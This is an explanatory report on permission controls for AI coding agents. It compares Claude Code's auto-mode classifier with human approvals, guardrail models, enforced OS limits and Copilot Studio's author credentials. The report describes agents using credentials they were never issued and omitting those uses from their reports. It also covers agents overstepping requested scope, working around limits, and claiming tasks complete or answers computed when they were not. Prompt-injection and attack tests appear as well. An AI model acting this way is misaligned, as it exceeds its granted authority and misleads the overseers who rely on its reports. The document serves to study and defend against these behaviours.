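The November column applies to version 2.1.283 or later, in the terminal and in the VS Code editor. Organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for US health-privacy law still start in Manual. Administrators can turn auto mode off, and developers who had already chosen a default keep that default. If a script runs in Manual with nobody to answer prompts, Claude Code refuses anything that needs approval unless the operator has arranged approval another way, such as with a rule.

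From late October, Anthropic also made auto mode the default for new sessions in most of its other Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

### People and the classifier on the same commands

The main evidence for the change is an experiment with 1,053 professional testers, whom Anthropic hired through a research vendor. Each tester worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through the session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not that the study was about approvals.

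People refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89.0%. Anthropic adds that the classifier alone blocked 800 and people alone blocked 6, which implies that both blocked 137 and neither blocked 110.

| | Person refused | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

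If a firm stopped every command that either check refused, it would catch 137 + 800 + 6 = 943 commands, or 89.6%. Adding a person to the classifier therefore raises the catch rate by only 0.6 percentage points, and users would face all the interruptions that prompts bring.

The two checks also tend to fail on the same commands. People caught 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, whereas at their average catch rate of 13.6% they would have caught about 16. A human reviewer is therefore less useful as a backup to the classifier than the average suggests, perhaps because the commands it misses also look innocent to people.

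People also refused dangerous commands less often later in a session, about 17% of the time early on and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The drop fits approval fatigue, but each tester received only one planted command, so the comparison is between different people. Those who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

The study has other limits. Anthropic ran it on its own product and had a commercial interest in the result. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose from a bad command, and some may have assumed that a test environment was safe. But knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. Each session contained a single obvious danger, so the study provides little evidence about subtle ones. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the classifier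 would have blocked in the same sessions.

None of this seems likely to close the gap. If developers were three times as careful with their own code, they would still catch only about 41%. The result is strong evidence against asking people to approve dozens of commands in a row, but weak evidence about how well someone reviews one database migration a week. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

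Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June. A model graded them for harm, and 6.3% of the manually approved sessions contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This comparison is weaker than the experiment because users chose their own mode and the percentages describe only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, the auto figure would fall without any gain in safety.

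The payroll company Gusto saw at least one denial in about 10% of sessions. Anthropic treats this as a sign that the classifier is useful, but false blocks alone could produce the same figure. At a false-block rate of 0.4%, a session of 26 harmless tool calls has a 10% chance of at least one denial.

### Why the miss rates range from 6% to 81%

Published miss rates for auto mode vary widely, mostly because the test sets differ and partly because the classifier changed during the year.

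| Test | Dangerous cases | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2026 | 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 5.7% |
| Anthropic, March 2026 | 52 real actions that went beyond what staff had asked for | 17% |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | 1,053 clearly dangerous commands from the tester study | 11% |
| Apollo Research, reported by Anthropic in August 2026 | Synthetic attacks inserted into real coding sessions | 12%, then 7% |
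| Ji and colleagues, April 2026 | 142 unsafe actions after ambiguous requests | 81% |

The March figure of 17% rests on about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%, and it doesn't clearly differ from the 11% in August. The March cases were also harder, as they came from sessions in which Claude overstepped while trying to help. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misjudged the user's consent. For instance, it treated "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission for a force push, which the user had never mentioned.

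Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, tested the classifier against malicious actions. Anthropic improved the classifier using some of Apollo's successful attacks, and Apollo then tried a separate set that Anthropic had never received. In that set, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. The drop from 12% to 7% covers both sets together, so part of it comes from attacks Anthropic had already studied. Although the attacks were built to defeat the classifier, their clearly bad intent may make them easier to judge than a helpful agent's mistake.

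Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) report the 81% figure in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They wrote 128 requests in which the user's aim was clear but the exact target or scope often wasn't, such as "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812". Each simulated system also held very similar items that the agent had to leave alone, including other people's jobs. A fixed rule determined which targets the request covered. The agent attempted 253 changes, of which 142 were unsafe, and auto mode allowed 115 of the unsafe ones.

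Of the 115 unsafe changes that got through, 51 never reached the classifier because the agent made them by editing files in the project. Auto mode allows such edits without review, since developers can inspect and undo them through version control. In this test, the project folder also held the files that represented the state of the jobs and the storage, and an agent that couldn't find the proper command often edited those files directly. The setup is somewhat artificial, but real projects do keep deployment settings in ordinary files, and editing one can have effects well beyond the project.

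Of the 91 actions that the classifier reviewed and should have blocked, it still missed 64, or 70.3%. It also blocked 22 of 69 safe actions, so making it stricter wouldn't have solved the problem. When a request concerned a production system, the classifier blocked more safe and unsafe actions alike. Its miss rate fell from 88% to 75%, while its false-block rate rose from 9% to 35%. One would expect this from a model that reacts to how risky a command looks but lacks the facts to tell whether the target is the right one.

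Ji and colleagues don't think their result contradicts Anthropic's 17%. They deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets side by side, which presumably happens less often in ordinary work. They ran each request once, on one model, and the result describes the system as it was in April. Anthropic's current block list includes one of their scenarios, a cluster command that catches other users' jobs. Even so, the test exposes a weakness that a better model won't fully fix, because the cluster holds the record of whether job 4819 belongs to Alice or Bob, and the classifier doesn't receive the cluster's responses.

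Anthropic also commissioned a test of prompt injection, in which none of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But even with the safeguards off, the average success rate against its latest models was only 0.09%, so the models' own resistance explains nearly all of the result.

### Judging what a command does

A classifier that reads commands can also miss effects that depend on other files. The command "make clean && make" normally deletes old build files and rebuilds a program, but a file in the project determines what it deletes. The same command may remove temporary files in one project and the source code in another.

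*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes running the command first and deciding afterwards whether to approve it. Its system, Caper, takes a snapshot of the agent's container, runs the command there with the network off, and records what happens. Caper holds back the output and writes a short report of changed files, connection attempts and any credentials the command read. A language model compares the report with the user's request. If the model approves, the container keeps the changes. If not, Caper restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

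They tested it on SABER, a set of 682 tasks in which a normal request can lead to harm, and on 102 tasks of their own in which the harm is hidden inside a tool the user asks the agent to run. They paired each of their own tasks with a version that had the same request but a harmless tool.

| System | Harm on SABER | Harm when hidden in a tool | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
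| Caper in place of auto mode's classifier | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| Caper in the researchers' own harness | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The first two rows are the fairest comparison because the agent, the harness and the model that judged the actions were the same in both. However, the judge was an OpenAI model, and Anthropic normally uses one of its own, so the figures are better evidence about auto mode's design than about the product customers use.

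Wu and colleagues also asked the judge to predict a command's effects from the relevant files. This cut harm to 3.9%, below Caper's 7.8%, but the judge blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins. Observing the actual effects mainly gave the judge reason to approve commands, and it added only about half a second for each approved command.

Rolling back a container doesn't undo effects outside it. Caper can't recall an email or restore a database on another company's server, which is why it runs commands without a network. A program could also detect the test and delay its harmful actions, and neither set of tasks included such an attack. For a remote service, someone has to decide whether to allow a request before it is sent, or the service has to refuse it.

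### Whose credentials the commands use

Claude Code's modes, rules and classifier are all part of the harness, and remote services play no role in them. Soldani's user handbook, *Claude Code Complete* (2026), lists permission rules, sandboxes and operating-system isolation as the enforced controls. None of these gives the agent its own identity with a code host or cloud provider. The agent normally connects to those services under the developer's identity.

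*Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares coding agents with operating systems, whose designers have spent decades developing ways to give programs different rights. It finds that an agent has no principal of its own and that the model's decisions run by default with the user's full authority. Approval prompts and sandboxes narrow that authority from outside but create no second level of rights within the agent.

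The researchers tested Claude Code and similar tools from OpenAI and Google. In all 45 runs, a sub-agent could write outside the project folder exactly when its parent could. Under all three tools, a process could read the environment variables of another process that belonged to the same user, and developers often keep service keys in those variables. When the researchers asked the agent in Claude Code to read such a secret, it printed the secret in four of five runs. They used an OpenAI model in all three tools, so a Claude model might have refused more often, but the operating system would still have permitted the read.

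According to Anthropic, auto mode's classifier reviews a sub-agent's task before the sub-agent starts, applies the usual checks to its actions, and reviews its work at the end. If the final review finds a problem, the parent agent still receives the sub-agent's report, with a warning attached. Auto mode ignores any permission mode in the sub-agent's own settings. If the sub-agent uses the developer's login, the developer, agent and sub-agent all have the same identity at the service, whatever the harness does.

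An incident at Anthropic shows how much depends on the classifier once it replaces permission prompts. Someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a cloud role with full administrative control. The classifier flagged the mismatch and blocked the command. If the person's account had the right to grant that role, the cloud provider would have had no grounds to block it.

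The classifier is also meant to control which credentials an agent uses. By default, it lets the agent read keys from a project's settings file and send them to the matching service. It should block an agent that searches the machine for other keys after a login fails, as has happened at Anthropic. A credential that nobody had issued to the agent also played a part in the PocketOS deletion. The classifier has to infer from a command whether a key was meant for the task. A developer can remove the need to guess by running Claude Code in a container that holds only keys made for it, with no more rights than the work requires. The service can then refuse a forbidden action even if the classifier allows it.

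## Three experiments on rules, guardrail models and enforced limits

Anthropic's experiments compared its classifier with people clicking through permission prompts. They did not show how much a written rule achieves without a classifier behind it, or how much useful work an agent loses when the operating system imposes hard limits. Three studies from the second half of 2026 help answer these questions. One compares a file of instructions with a filter that blocks forbidden requests, another tests whether guardrail models can distinguish authorised operations from unauthorised ones, and the third measures how much useful work is lost under operating-system restrictions. None of them compares agents on a shared credential with agents that each have their own, so their results depend on the assumption that a limit already applies to the right agent.

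### A rules file against a gate

Developers usually write their rules for a coding agent in a text file in the project, which the agent reads when it starts. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny*, examined 481 public files written for Claude Code and checked whether the product had a built-in control for each security rule. Only 4% to 16% of the rules had one, depending on how closely the control had to match the rule. For example, a built-in deny rule can block a particular command, but no built-in control can enforce a ban on saving passwords to the code's history, because none reads the contents of what the agent saves. Unless somebody writes an extra check, most of these rules work only if the model follows them.

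In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026), an independent researcher, tested a rules file in situations that tempt an agent to break it. Dhuri deposited the hypotheses and analysis code before the first run, which makes it hard to pick a flattering analysis afterwards. The file had 278 words, and each boundary test added one rule about the boundary being tested. Dhuri ran these tests on three coding agents: Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI, and OpenCode running a DeepSeek model. Their permission prompts were switched off, and the tests used four kinds of temptation.

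- The approved address for a service refuses the request, and the documentation lists an older address, marked "do not use", that would do the job.
- The agent's token has expired or belongs to the wrong environment. A more powerful token sits in a file that the task doesn't need, and the documentation describes a destructive administrative command.
- Text in a file, a code comment or a server's response tells the agent to send its token to another address.
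- A project file recommends an invented software package for a job that Python's own library can do.

In some runs, a gate stood between the agent and a mock service. The gate was a program that used no language model. It refused and logged any request on a fixed list and let everything else through. The agents worked with no file, the rules file, or a neutral file of about the same length that contained no checkable rule. Each of the three agents attempted five projects per boundary, giving 15 runs for each boundary and file condition.

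| Boundary | No file, gate on: runs with an attempt | Rules file, gate on: runs with an attempt | Neutral file, no gate: runs in which the request reached the service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused address | 1 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 1 of 15 |
| Destructive command | 0 of 15 | 1 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| Planted instruction | 2 of 15 | 1 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| Total | 3 of 45 | 2 of 45 | 7 of 45 |

With the gate in place, agents tried to cross a boundary in 5 of 90 runs, and the gate blocked all 11 of their requests. With the neutral file and no gate, agents crossed a boundary in 4 of 60 runs. These fractions aren't directly comparable, because the first covers attempts at the three boundaries in the table, while the second covers only completed violations and includes the package test. The closest equivalent to 5 of 90 is the 7 of 45 in the table's last column, which includes three runs where the mock service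 itself refused the requests. OpenCode accounts for 11 of the 12 runs counted in the table, so the gap between 6% and 16% may reflect a few unlucky projects for one agent.

Dhuri's study can't show whether the rules file changes how often agents cross. The plan was to run the no-file and rules-file versions twice each, once without the gate to measure the agents' own behaviour and once with it. Because of a script error, which Dhuri discovered on 12 November, both versions ran only with the gate. The gate prevented agents from crossing whatever the file contained, so the two versions can be compared only on the number of attempts, 3 against 2.

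The sample was also too small. The registered analysis required at least 20 runs per version for a verdict, but the boundary tests had only 15 because the prepaid credit for a fourth agent, Google's Gemini CLI, ran out before those tests. If no agent crosses a boundary in 15 runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 20%. To have a good chance of detecting a file that halved an attempt rate of 7%, a researcher would need roughly 670 independent runs per version.

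### A token that nobody had issued

The clearest change in behaviour came in the five projects where the agent's own token didn't work and a more powerful one was in the repository. OpenCode used the more powerful token in all five runs without a rules file and in four of five with the neutral file. The rules file for this test included a ban on using any credential not given for the task, and with that file the found token never reached the service.

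In one of those five runs, though, OpenCode took an administrator's token from a backup file and used it to try the destructive command, which the gate blocked. The agent made seven forbidden requests in that run. Its final report cited the rules file's requirement that a second person confirm such a command, so the model had apparently received the rules, but they didn't prevent the attempts.

All ten runs, five with the rules file and five without, took place behind the gate, so the script error doesn't affect this comparison. Counting the blocked attempt, the agent used a token it had not been given in all five runs without the file and in one of the five with it. If the file made no difference, a split at least this lopsided in its favour would occur about 2.4% of the time. That is suggestive, but Dhuri looked at many secondary measures, and this was the one that stood out. The result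 also comes from a single agent. Another agent, Claude Code, reported finding the token in two runs without the file and did not use it.

OpenCode used a found token to reach the service nine times, and its final reports left out three of those uses. Dhuri also left four companies' API keys in every agent's environment by mistake. One run printed all four, but no agent used another vendor's key.

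Whether a written ban works depends on the model. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) found that an explicit prohibition stopped two models from bypassing a read-only file but did not stop a third, Kimi K3.

Agents can also interpret the same rule differently, which sharply lowered one agent's score in Dhuri's main set of programming tasks. The rules file told agents to implement exactly what each task specified, and to require an idempotency key, a label that lets a server recognise a repeated request, wherever a client might retry an operation. Codex CLI applied the second rule to functions that the task hadn't mentioned, so Dhuri's hidden tests, which never sent such a key, failed. Its score fell from 99.0% without the file to 67.7% with it, while the other three agents' scores changed by less than 2.5 points. In 11 of its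 36 steps with the file, Codex CLI reported the task complete although fewer than half the hidden tests passed.

Codex CLI's reading was defensible, as Dhuri admits, and a better-written line might have had no downside. But a gate's list of forbidden requests has the same effect on every agent, no matter how each one interprets the instructions.

### Can a guardrail model recognise permission?

A second language model can review operations that nobody listed beforehand, as Claude Code's classifier does. Ji and colleagues found that the classifier often approved changes to the wrong person's jobs, partly because it had no record of who owned each job. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead tested a reviewer that has all the relevant evidence and only has to judge it.

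They wrote scenarios in which an identical operation appears in four contexts. Two authorise it and two don't, so a guardrail that always approves or always refuses is right exactly half the time. For instance, a refund of the same amount to the same recipient is allowed while an employee's delegation is active and forbidden after someone revokes it. Three security specialists labelled the contexts independently and agreed on 186 of 200. The test set had 40 scenarios, or 160 decisions.

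| Guardrail | Forbidden operations allowed (of 80) | Authorised operations allowed (of 80) | No usable answer (of 160) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, with reasoning | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| GPT-OSS Safeguard | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6 | 65 | 0 |
| NeMo self-check | 14 | 72 | 0 |
| Granite Guardian | 17 | 69 | 0 |
| PolicyGuard | 47 | 46 | 67 |
| Nemotron | 58 | 76 | 12 |
| Qwen3Guard | 72 | 80 | 0 |

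Two of the eight were perfect. Qwen3Guard let through 72 of the 80 forbidden operations because it classifies text by whether it is harmful, and a refund request is harmless text no matter who sends it. Jing and colleagues included it as a control, but the result matters to anyone buying a guardrail, because a product can be good at detecting harmful content and almost useless for checking authority.

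Not every model with a perfect score repeated it in a second test. Jing and colleagues took 1,215 requests from public examples for OpenFGA and Cedar, two programs that compute access decisions from formal rules. Qwen3.5-27B was right on 99.1% of them, GPT-OSS Safeguard on 84.2% and Qwen3.5-9B on 69.4%. The smaller Qwen model approved 261 of the 448 forbidden requests, and Safeguard refused 174 of the 767 permitted ones. In one case, Safeguard denied Diana access to an expense she had submitted because it missed the rules that made submitters editors and let editors view expenses. The larger Qwen model's only wrong approval let Bob view a folder because he owned a document inside it.

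Jing and colleagues marked the models against the output of OpenFGA and Cedar, so the two engines were correct on all these requests by definition. Qwen3.5-27B typically generated about 2,700 tokens per decision and still made 11 mistakes. An organisation whose rules are already in a form that an engine can evaluate should therefore use the engine rather than a model. A model is more useful where the policy is ordinary prose or the evidence of permission is an email, because an engine cannot evaluate either.

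### Blocks that are not refusals

A guardrail can also stop an operation by failing to give a readable answer. Jing and colleagues asked Qwen3.5-9B to return its decision with a structured list of reasons, and the surrounding program blocked the operation whenever it couldn't read the result. In one run, this arrangement blocked all 80 forbidden operations, but also 70 of the 80 authorised ones. The model had correctly refused 22 of the forbidden operations, and the program blocked the other 58 because the model's output was malformed.

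Once its output was forced into a fixed format, the model gave a usable answer every time, completed 71 authorised operations and still let through no forbidden ones. In repeated runs with more random sampling, it let through up to six forbidden operations. A record of blocked attempts can't show whether a guardrail applies the policy correctly unless the record separates refusals from malfunctions.

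Adding a second reviewer can help a lot or do far more harm than good. When both must approve, putting Qwen3.5-27B after Qwen3.5-9B removes 260 of the smaller model's 261 wrong approvals, along with 8 lawful ones. Putting Safeguard after Qwen3.5-27B removes one wrong approval and 171 lawful ones.

Suppose a wrong approval costs r times as much as a wrongful refusal. On the test requests, Safeguard is worth adding to Qwen3.5-27B only if r is above 171. More than a third of those requests were forbidden, which is presumably far more than in normal work. If a share π of requests is forbidden and the error rates stay the same, the threshold is

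r = ((1 − π) / π) × 171 × 448 / 767.

At π = 1%, that comes to nearly 9,900. A firm might accept this for wiring a million dollars abroad, but not for small refunds.

Jing and colleagues gave each reviewer the relevant grants and revocations as text and tested one decision at a time. The experiments did not test whether a system could fetch those records, confirm that they are genuine and match them to the agent making the request. A real deployment has to do all three, and the matching is impossible if the agents share an account.

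### Limits that the operating system enforces

In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) measured how a broad set of enforced limits affects ordinary work, which neither earlier study did. They used Boundary-Bench, a program that adds security restrictions to an existing test of coding agents. They ran 12 model-harness pairs on 89 command-line tasks, such as building a program from source or repairing a code repository. Each pair attempted every task three times at each of three levels.

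| Level | Rights of the agent's account | Files it may change | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Administrator | Any | Open |
| Non-root | Ordinary user, with no way to become administrator | Those open to an ordinary user | Open |
| NIST-derived high | Ordinary user, with further privileges removed | Its workspace, temporary files and its own caches | 205 approved domains, plus the model's own service |

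Each level keeps the restrictions of the one before. The strictest is named after the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, whose catalogue of security controls guided the design, but the level is not a certified configuration.

Linux enforces the limits by making most of the file system read-only and sending all network traffic through a filter that the agent doesn't have permission to change. Every program the agent starts inherits these limits, so the agent can't get around them by running a script.

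Davidovich and colleagues didn't tell the agents about any of this. An agent discovered a limit only when an operation failed with an ordinary error message.

All 12 pairs did worse and cost more to run at the strictest level. Success rates fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and costs rose by 16% to 167%.

| Model | Success, control | Success, non-root | Success, strictest | Added cost, strictest |
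|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 82.0% | 73.0% | 74.9% | 167% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.9% | 72.3% | 74.2% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 77.5% | 68.2% | 65.2% | 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 71.9% | 56.6% | 53.9% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.4% | 60.3% | 55.1% | 21% |
| Average of all 12 | 73.7% | 61.4% | 59.4% | 41% |

Grok 4.5's success rate fell the least, but its average cost per task rose the most, from about 52 cents to $1.39. GPT-5.6 Luna stayed cheap but failed more often. A firm that chose its model using an unrestricted test would not see either result.

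The averages also show that losing administrator rights accounts for about 12 of the 14 points. Adding the network and file restrictions, which sound harsher, took away only two more. Those restrictions could have a larger effect on their own, because many tasks that would have failed under them had already failed without administrator rights.

Seven of the 89 tasks have no solution that complies with the strictest level. Six require the agent to install software or write settings in a protected system folder. The seventh needs a file from Hugging Face, a model and dataset sharing website that isn't on the approved list. When these seven are excluded, average success still falls from 72.5% to 65.1%, so roughly half of the overall loss comes from tasks that can't be completed within the rules. A better agent wouldn't help with those, so the organisation has to grant an exception or give the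 job to a person.

Each task comes with a reference solution, which Davidovich and colleagues replayed under the strictest level before interpreting the agents' results. On the 50 tasks where the reference solution still worked, the agents' success rate barely changed, from 73.8% to 71.8%, and costs rose 14%. On the 32 tasks where the researchers had to write a new solution that respected the limits, the success rate fell from 70.3% to 54.5%, and costs rose to 2.6 times the original. A firm could run its existing scripts under a proposed policy and use the failures to predict where agents will struggle.

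The exact percentages will soon be out of date. The tasks come from version 2.1 of Terminal-Bench, a public benchmark. The project has introduced version 3.0 because many of the earlier tasks had become too easy to show differences between models.

### How agents react to refusals

Agents rarely gave up when a limit stopped them. On the 82 tasks that remained possible, the share of runs that ended early rose only from 2.4% to 2.7%, while the share that ran out of time rose from 12.0% to 16.4% and the share that finished with a wrong solution rose from 12.8% to 15.5%. Successful runs with restrictions used 26% more tokens than successful runs of the same task without them.

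Davidovich and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Luna 100 times on each of two tasks under the strictest level and read all 200 transcripts. The median cost roughly tripled on both tasks, almost entirely because the agent tried to work around the limits by building missing tools from source or looking for substitute data. These workarounds kept the success rate at 84% on one task, but on the other it fell from 90% to 29%.

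The form of a refusal seems to affect how often the blocked request is repeated. Runs that hit the network filter averaged 10.5 refusals, compared with 1.4 for runs that lacked some administrator right. By a rough count, 62% of the network refusals were repeat requests to a destination that the filter had already blocked, with up to 86 repeats for a single destination. The model didn't choose all of these, because software package installers often retry automatically. Operations that failed because a file system was read-only, or because the system did not permit them, produced no repeats. The filter returned only an error code, and a message that named the rule and said it was permanent might have prevented many of the repeats.

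A refusal can also lead to a false success. The task that needed the blocked Hugging Face file was to report the number of tokens in a dataset. In 13 runs the agent submitted the expected number anyway, and the automatic checker accepted it because it checked only the number. In one case that Davidovich and colleagues describe, the agent had neither downloaded the data nor counted anything, and they think the model may have memorised the answer. In work where nobody knows the right number beforehand, the same behaviour would give the firm an invented figure.

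Agents behaved better in one of Dhuri's tests. When the approved address refused a request, they stopped and reported it in all 30 runs behind the gate, although in one run the agent tried the forbidden address first. Their documentation marked that address as off limits. The agents in Boundary-Bench had no way to tell a security policy from a badly configured computer, for which a workaround is often the right response.

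An agent's persistence becomes dangerous when its workaround is to use somebody else's credential. Lim and Neo staged cases in which a service rejected the agent's own credential and a colleague's valid one was in a nearby file. Depending on the model, the agent used the colleague's credential in 1 to 6 of every 100 audits. A network filter wouldn't catch this if the agent is allowed to contact the service. Tight limits could make it more common, since an agent that is refused more often has more occasions to look for another way in. Organisations should therefore clear stray credentials from the agent's environment before tightening permissions.

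### What enforcement adds to a prompt

Davidovich and colleagues measured the drawbacks of limits but not the harm they prevent. Millstone, Akidau and colleagues tried to measure both in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026). They work for Redpanda, a data company, and tested a simplified version of its system. The system puts a program between an agent and a service. The program examines each request before the service acts on it, and can remove records or fields from the reply before the model receives it.

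The researchers compared agents that had rules only in their prompts with agents that also had the checkpoint. They used four models and mock versions of two business services, and some tasks included an attacker who adapted to the agent's replies. They counted a failure when protected data entered the agent's context, an exact protected value appeared in its answer, or the agent completed a forbidden change. Across 3,621 trials, the failure rate was 57.6% with prompts alone and 0.2% with the checkpoint.

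That first figure is far higher than the few attempts Dhuri recorded, mainly because it includes reading protected data, which an agent can do by accident with a broad search.

The checkpoint reduced the share of tasks that agents fulfilled from 79.1% to 60.9%. That drop overstates the damage to legitimate work, because some of the tasks fulfilled without the checkpoint involved a violation. The share of trials in which the agent did useful, permitted work without a violation rose by about 22 points, although the 95% confidence interval runs from 10 to 35. In four final answers, the agent still worked out and revealed an exact protected value that had never entered its context, presumably from data it was allowed to have.

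Together with the other results, this suggests that written rules, guardrail models and enforced limits should do different jobs. The ban on found credentials may have cut OpenCode's attempts, but only the gate stopped the one that remained. Limits that must hold therefore belong in a program outside the model, while a guardrail model can handle cases that can't be reduced to a list, provided it has the evidence. The written rules should describe the enforced limits so that an agent doesn't spend an hour discovering them. None of these studies tested whether this would save that time, but the repeated requests in Boundary-Bench make it reasonable to expect.

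Millstone and colleagues' checkpoint also needs a reliable way to identify the agent. The data's owner sets a maximum for everyone, and each agent has a policy that can only narrow it. The surrounding platform attaches an identity to the request where the agent can't write, and the checkpoint uses that identity to choose the policy. Without it, an agent could escape its policy and get everything the owner's maximum allows.

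## Copilot Studio: agents that act with their author's credentials

An enforced limit protects little if the system applies it to the wrong person. This can happen in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents with little or no programming. With a single setting, an employee who builds an agent can let everyone who uses it work through that employee's own login.

### Building and sharing an agent

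Microsoft calls the people who build these agents makers or authors. An author writes the agent's instructions and adds tools. Many of the tools are connectors, which are ready-made links to services such as SharePoint (Microsoft's document store) or Salesforce (which holds customer records). The author then publishes the agent, for instance in the workplace chat program Teams, and shares it with a few colleagues or the whole organisation.

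Most connectors need a login, and the agent's author chooses whose login to use. Under user authentication, each person who talks to the agent signs in with their own account. Under author authentication, which Microsoft now also calls "maker-provided credentials", the agent uses a connection the author set up while building it. Microsoft's *Use Power Platform connectors (preview) in Copilot Studio* lists user authentication as the default. But Microsoft warns that certain tools default to the author's credentials, so an author who never opens the setting could end up with either.

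Microsoft recommends author authentication for low-risk lookups, such as a weather forecast or the support number for a postal code. Agent authors also use it to share access that their colleagues lack. A tutorial by Pentyala (2025) presents it as the way to let users view or submit records in a database they have no permission to open.

Duffy (2026) asked for the same thing on Microsoft's support forum, in *How can I publish a CoPilot from Studio*. Duffy had read-only access to ServiceNow, a system for handling IT requests, and wanted teammates without accounts there to get answers from it through an agent. The agent kept asking them to sign in until a coworker pointed out the maker-credentials setting, which solved the problem. The teammates' need was real and the access was modest, but the setting lets an author share access to a system that somebody else controls. The exchange doesn't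 mention whether the people responsible for ServiceNow had agreed.

### One question about a salary

Suppose a payroll administrator builds an agent that answers questions about pay, gives it a tool for looking up employees' records, and shares it with the whole company. A salesperson with no access to the payroll system asks the agent what the head of marketing earns.

With user authentication, the agent asks the salesperson to sign in. The payroll system receives the request under the salesperson's name and refuses it because the salesperson lacks permission. If the system logs refusals, the entry shows an attempt by the salesperson. As with other borrowed logins, the agent may not appear in the log, according to *The Identity Problem* (2026), an independent guide to Microsoft's agent security.

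With author authentication, the administrator signed in once, while building the agent, and the agent reuses that connection for every user. The payroll system receives the request under the credentials of an administrator who may read salaries, so it returns the figure. The agent's instructions may forbid it to reveal other people's pay, but the agent already has the figure, and only the model's compliance with those instructions keeps it from the user.

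| | User authentication | Author authentication |
|---|---|---|
| Name the payroll system receives | Salesperson | Payroll administrator |
| Result | Refusal | The salary |
| Payroll log | Refused attempt by the salesperson | Ordinary lookup by the administrator |
| Sign-in log for the payroll connection | Salesperson's sign-in | No sign-in by the salesperson |

The payroll log may be even less informative than the table suggests. *The Identity Problem* warns that the log may show the connecting service instead of the author, and in either case it doesn't show the salesperson's name.

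The lookups may not trigger an alarm, because they pass every check. The login is genuine, the administrator has the right to read salaries, and administrators routinely look them up. A monitoring program might notice thousands of lookups at three in the morning, but a few dozen during office hours would look like ordinary work. The agent is a confused deputy like Hardy's compiler, except that here an employee deliberately set it up to use borrowed authority.

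Such an agent can use only the operations its author added, so Microsoft's description of every user as inheriting the author's permissions is a little too broad. If the administrator added only a lookup, the salesperson can't get the agent to change a salary. But an author can also add a whole connector, with every operation it offers.

The agent's access also changes when its author's access does. If the administrator is promoted and gains access to executives' pay, so does everyone who uses the agent, even though nobody has edited the agent. If the administrator leaves and the company closes the account, the agent will probably stop working.

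### When nobody is there to sign in

Author authentication is harder to abolish because many agents start on their own when an event occurs, such as the arrival of a time sheet, with no user present to sign in. Microsoft's *Add an event trigger* says these triggers can use only the author's credentials, and warns that the agent may give people access to data they shouldn't have.

If a company forbids author credentials, its background agents stop working. Microsoft explains that each tool call then requires a live user to sign in, so a scheduled agent fails because it has no credentials.

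The shortcut is also more convenient in ordinary conversations, where new users may see repeated requests to connect. Some of Microsoft's suggested remedies keep each user's limits in place. With single sign-on, for example, a user signs in once in Teams and the agent acts with that user's rights. Another remedy gives the application its own permissions, which removes the prompts but also means that access no longer depends on the user's rights. An author who only wants to stop the prompts may not notice the difference.

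Microsoft scheduled a 30 July 2026 preview of triggers that run in the background with each end user's credentials. An agent could then process an employee's expense receipts overnight under that employee's account. This weakens the case for using the author's credentials when the work belongs to one person. It helps less with a job such as checking the whole company's time sheets, which no single employee's account should have to cover.

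### An identity for the agent

For work that belongs to the organisation, the obvious alternative is to give the agent its own account. Microsoft does this through Entra Agent ID, an extension of its identity service.

*Entra Agent IDs* (Bertram, 2026) describes a blueprint as a template for creating agent identities that also holds the credentials. Each agent identity has its own permissions but no password or key, so the blueprint obtains tokens for it. An agent that needs a mailbox or a place in Teams can also have a user account, which has no password and can't hold privileged administrator roles.

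According to Microsoft, an agent with its own identity can use either rights that an administrator gave it directly or rights that a user delegated to it. When the rights are delegated, Microsoft issues a token that identifies both the user and the agent.

Every new Copilot Studio agent now receives an Agent ID, and administrators can't opt out. KBY Technologies' *Copilot Studio Entra Agent ID* found that Microsoft's pages give conflicting start dates for this, May and July 2026. Older agents may still use an ordinary application registration, but Microsoft began gradually migrating them on 24 August.

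An agent with an Agent ID, its own identity in the company directory, may still read salaries as the payroll administrator. Microsoft's *App registration, agent identities, and authentication for Copilot Studio* says the main benefit is that administrators can see which connectors an agent uses. Entra enforces limits on the agent's identity only when the agent runs in Teams. In other channels, the connectors log in as they did before. Custom connectors and MCP servers, which link agents to outside tools, don't appear among the listed permissions. That guidance predates the compulsory identities, so Microsoft may have extended enforcement since.

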